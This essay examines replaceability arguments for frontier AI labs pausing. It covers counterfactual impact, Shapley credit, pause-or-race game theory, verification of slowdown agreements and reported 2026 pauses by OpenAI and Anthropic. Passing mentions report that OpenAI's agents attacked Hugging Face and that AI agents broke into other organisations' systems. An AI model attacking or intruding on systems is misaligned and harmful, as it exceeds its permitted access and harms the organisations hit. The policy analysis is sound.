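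A critic on the forum imagined a driver whose bus goes off a cliff, only for Superman to catch it and carry it to its destination early. The driver would get half the credit for the early arrival. One suggested remedy was to count only people with broadly similar goals. That may work among charities, but companies and governments rarely agree about whose goals are similar, and each has a reason to prefer the list that makes its own share look best.

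### Impact above a replacement-level person

Another proposal on the EA Forum tries to make counterfactual impact easier to estimate, without dividing credit. It compares four measures of the effect of a person taking a job. The first counts everything she does in the job. The second subtracts what the next candidate would have done in it, and the third subtracts what a barely qualified person would have done. The fourth compares everything that happens in the world if she takes the job with everything that happens if she doesn't. The fourth measure is the correct one, but nobody can observe it, so the proposal uses the third as an approximation. Baseball analysts do the same when they estimate how many more games a team wins with a player than with the best substitute it could easily call up.

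To see why this might work, suppose a field has three equally important posts and hires the best people available. Dana would do 10 units of work a year, Eli 8, Fay 6 and Gus 3.

| | People hired | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dana | Eli, Fay, Gus | 17 |
| With Dana | Dana, Eli, Fay | 24 |

Dana adds 7 units. Comparing her only with Eli gives 2 because that comparison leaves out the rest of the displacement chain. Comparing her with Gus, the one who drops out, gives 7. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a similar chain of software developers at three charities.

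The proposal also includes a simulation of 10,000 choices between two fields. In one version, 1,000 candidates compete for 100 jobs in the larger field, and 100 compete for 10 jobs in the smaller one. The typical level of talent is the same in both, so the choice should be about even. The larger field comes out ahead 49 per cent of the time under the full calculation and 53 per cent under the replacement-level measure, but only 26 per cent under comparison with the next candidate. The next candidate tends to be further behind in a small field, which makes a newcomer there look harder to replace than she is.

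Both the example and the simulation assume a fixed number of posts. If labs create posts when good applicants appear, Gus may keep a job, and Dana adds more than 7. The barely qualified person is also hard to identify. For someone joining a frontier lab, he might be the weakest researcher at that lab, at any frontier lab, or anywhere in machine learning, and these people could differ enormously. The forum writer thought there was only a 15 per cent chance that the measure would noticeably improve the impact of people who used it to choose careers.

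### Which measure answers which question

The example of the two labs that brought a milestone forward by 54 months shows why people who agree on all the facts can still misunderstand each other about replaceability.

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should A go ahead, if B will do so regardless? | A's counterfactual impact | A brings the milestone forward by 6 months |
| Should a government stop both labs? | The labs' joint counterfactual impact | Together they bring it forward by 54 months |
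| How should they split a $9 million bill for the harm done by the earlier date? | Shapley values, once they agree who the parties are | A pays $5 million and B pays $4 million |

A's figure of 6 months assumes that B's plans are fixed. If there were a 25 per cent chance that B would stop once A did, the expected date without A would be month 24 (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 60), and A's counterfactual impact would be 18 months. So A needs to predict B's reaction before it can use the measure.

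The Shapley value is more useful for looking back. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) use a version of it to help explain why an outcome occurred. It also gives companies a consistent way to divide a shared bill, provided that someone else decides who has to pay. Someone choosing between jobs needs to know her counterfactual impact rather than her Shapley value, and comparing herself with a barely qualified person gives a reasonable first estimate if the number of posts is roughly fixed.

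None of these figures measures blame. Parfit denied that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, and thought that each of his two gunmen deserved more than half the blame a lone murderer would. If five more labs join in and a lab's share of the harm falls from 20 to 10, it may owe less compensation, but its actions and its reasons for them have not changed.

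## Whether others fill the gap when one developer holds back

Whenever someone asks frontier AI companies to slow down, the companies have to predict how their rivals would react. They often answer that others would carry on, so they now use the replaceability argument, once an excuse for starting, to justify continuing.

### How rivals could take over the work

Suppose a developer does a share *s* of the field's research and stops, and others replace a fraction *f* of what it would have done. The field's research then falls by

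s × (1 − f)

With s at 0.3 and f at 0.6, it falls by 12 per cent.

When one developer holds back, rivals can take over its work in several ways. Researchers who want to build the most powerful models will look for jobs at companies that still build them. If the developer gives up its chips, other companies can buy or rent them. Its customers will switch once its products fall behind, and their money will pay for more research elsewhere. Rivals may speed up because they see a chance to take the lead, or they may take more care because a dangerous competitor has gone.

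Suppose the field does 100 units of research a year, 30 of them at the developer that stops. Its former staff do 10 units at other labs, its chips allow rivals to do another 6, and its customers' money pays for 5 more. Rivals also do 3 fewer units because they feel less hurried. The net effect is that other labs replace 18 of the 30 units, so f is 0.6.

Part of the gap may stay open because rivals lack chips. A developer that stops training but goes on serving customers will probably keep most of its own, and a rival that hires its researchers may have no hardware for their experiments. New customers can even slow a rival's research, because running models for them uses chips that researchers want. Whatever alarmed the developer may also alarm its competitors, or persuade a government to restrain them. In that case f can be negative:

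| Response of the other developers | f | Change in the field's research |
|---|---|---|
| They do 33 extra units | 1.1 | Up 3% |
| They replace all the lost work | 1 | None |
| They replace 18 of the 30 units | 0.6 | Down 12% |
| They carry on as before | 0 | Down 30% |
| They cut their own research by 15 units | −0.5 | Down 45% |

If the field's pace falls by 12 per cent for a year, the field ends up about 44 days behind. If the developer never returns and the pace is otherwise constant, a milestone five years away arrives about eight months late.

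If a developer pauses for two weeks, hardly anyone changes jobs and nobody has time to resell a data centre, so rivals make up very little of the lost work. But the developer can make up some of it itself, for instance if its researchers spend the pause planning experiments. A short pause may therefore have almost no effect even if no rival reacts to it.

### What Karnofsky thinks a pause would achieve

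Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said other AI companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care.

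Karnofsky then considered what would happen if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. Although he would like AI to develop more slowly, he thought their staying away would be bad on balance. He believes that a competitive company can reduce the risks in ways that others can't, such as by making safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. He is married to Anthropic's president, and told Wiblin that he was not neutral.

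Wiblin also asked at what level of capability Anthropic should stop. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said that capability alone would not decide the question. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve politically. A pause might convince the world that the danger was real and lead to regulation, or people might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on.

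So estimating f involves some political forecasting. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that rivals replace 60 per cent of the lost research, and a 10 per cent chance that the announcement leads governments to halve the research of every other company. The expected fall in total research is then 17.3 per cent (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 65), rather than 12 per cent.

History gives some support to Karnofsky's pessimism about companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing. In its account, the scientists helped keep DNA research from outrunning safety, while Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max as it tried to catch up with Airbus. The article concludes that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

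Critics reply that companies like Anthropic help create the competitors they fear. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Wiblin suggested a milder version to Karnofsky, that with one fewer competitor, the others might feel able to take a little more care. Karnofsky answered that most of the slowdown would come from the loss of people working on capabilities.

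The dispute is mainly about what the other developers want, and less about ethics than it may seem. Karnofsky accepts that, on problems like littering, people should act as they would want like-minded people to act. But he denies that his rivals are like-minded, and thinks his own decision to leave the race would have very little connection with their decisions.

### When the belief makes itself true

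A two-player game shows why that matters. Labs A and B each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A and then for B:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs do best when both pause. But if A expects B to race, A does better by racing too, since it gets 2 rather than 0. B reasons the same way about A. If each expects the other to race, the expectation is self-fulfilling, because both then race and each can point to the other as proof that it was right.

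Both developers can end up racing even if neither is certain that the other will race. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will pause, pausing is worth 2.4 to A (0.6 × 4) and racing is worth 2.6 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2). A therefore races even though it thinks B will probably pause. Pausing is the better choice for A only if it thinks the chance that B will pause is more than two thirds.

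This situation might arise in a race between countries as well as companies. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that distinguishes four cases. In the case it calls "Trust", both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In the other three, both sides pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard hurries to catch up.

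Karnofsky's rivals have different preferences. Suppose B doesn't believe in the danger, so it values both labs racing at 2 and both pausing at only 1. It still gets 3 from racing alone and 0 from pausing alone. B will race whatever A does, so A is right to expect B to race, and A's expectation doesn't cause B to do so.

#### What a conditional promise changes

Now suppose A promises to pause if B does, and to resume if B doesn't. If B believes this, it expects that both will pause if it pauses, which is worth 4 to B, and that both will soon be racing if it races, which is worth 2. So B pauses. A has no reason to break the promise, because pausing together is also the best outcome for A.

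A promise can help even when each lab would most like to race alone. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does. But if A promises to match B, and can see what B is doing and respond at once, B still has to choose between 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. A would now gain by cheating once B had paused, so somebody has to be able to hold A to its promise.

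How fast A can detect cheating matters too. If B secretly races for a fraction *t* of a one-year agreement before A notices and starts racing again, B gets 5*t* + 2(1 − *t*). B does better than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement only if *t* is greater than two thirds, which means A takes more than eight months to notice. The agreement would be much more fragile if a few months of secret research could give B a permanent lead.

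If the other lab would rather both labs race than both pause, no promise to pause will persuade it to stop racing. But lab A loses little by making the promise, because it can keep racing too.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies paused some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks used to train its models) for several weeks.

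OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

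Anthropic then put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month as OpenAI's second pause, and two more models on 9 November, when GPT-6.1 Astra was still off the market. But Anthropic must have been developing Opus 5.5 for some time before that pause, so the release is very unlikely to have been a response to it. Showing that Anthropic filled a gap would require evidence that it did something it would not otherwise have done, such as bringing a training run forward or hiring researchers who left OpenAI because of the pause.

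OpenAI's competitive disadvantage isn't evidence of replacement either, because a developer that holds back loses ground even if its rivals don't speed up. The same applies to Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Rivals could have caught up by working at their usual speed, in which case f was zero.

Anthropic's delay doesn't show that restraint spreads, because Anthropic could have decided on it without OpenAI's example. Both companies had seen AI agents break into other organisations' systems that summer, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done if the same incidents had happened and OpenAI had kept training.

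Comparing rivals' progress before and after a pause doesn't solve this problem. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. If OpenAI's competitors sped up in the autumn, that may have been the cause, rather than OpenAI's pause.

The pauses were also too short to have a clearly visible effect. If a developer does 30 per cent of the field's research, stops completely for two weeks and nobody makes up any of the lost work, the field falls about four days behind (14 × 0.3). Release dates move by weeks for many reasons, so outsiders could not detect a delay that small.

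Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an even smaller figure for Anthropic's six-week delay. Modelling by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. If the company keeps to this, Lifland expects it to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

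Some critics doubt that Anthropic lost anything by the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that the company kept releasing products. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent the morning the news came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

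Companies' internal records would provide better evidence. Rivals' training schedules from before and after a pause would show whether they had changed their plans, and their recruitment records would show how many staff they had gained from the developer that paused. Even with these records, a pause of a few weeks would reveal little about what happens when a developer stops for good, because most of the ways rivals could fill the gap take months or years.

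### Offers to slow down together

The political response that Karnofsky wanted to predict is easier to see. In June, Anthropic asked for the option to pause, and within days OpenAI called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*). On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

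The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) relays the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The industry as a whole could do so, but any one signatory's employer can stop only its own share. The think tank IFP says the request is for the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. People who would pause only if others did too have good reason to ask for that.

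After Amodei's September essay, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

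These endorsements are evidence against Karnofsky's claim that the other developers don't want to slow down, but they are easy to make. Altman also qualified his. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean stopping. He added that competitive pressure would never justify recklessness, and that companies shouldn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, a complaint that a lab in the "Trust" game would share.

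#### Who has to join, and who checks

A promise to slow down only if every rival does so is easy to make, but its condition is hard to meet. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's June pledge took this form and "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. If even one developer had the preferences Karnofsky describes, the others' promises would not require them to slow down.

Companies could instead agree to pause once enough of them had joined. If those that do 70 per cent of frontier research stopped, the others would have to more than triple their output to replace all the lost work, and would probably run out of chips and experienced staff long before that. If they replaced a fifth of it, the field's research would still fall by 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8), compared with 12 per cent when one large developer stopped alone. An estimate of f based on one developer pausing alone is therefore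 a poor guide to the effect of a joint pause.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei's plan makes limits on the speed of progress depend on coordination between companies. Some of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. By November he was proposing a law that included limits on the speed of progress. OpenAI wants labs to agree that nobody should pass certain levels of capability without showing that their safeguards are good enough. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty for a lab that breaks the rules.

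OpenAI has started publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word of a text, to help establish a common measure of progress. Diario TI reports that outsiders can't verify the figures because OpenAI calculates them with internal code. A developer's conditional promise to hold back gives rivals little reassurance if they can't check whether it is being kept.

The New Indian Express compares the problem of verifying an agreement about pace with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. It says that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. An evaluator inside the company would have a better chance of telling them apart, so Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying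 any such agreement.

Amodei's commitment places no such evaluators in Chinese companies, and governments have been less willing than the labs to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express argues that export controls on chips are not enough, because in the Leuven model a laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips.

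Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. It would use up less if they depend on new American models to learn from, because they would then slow down too.
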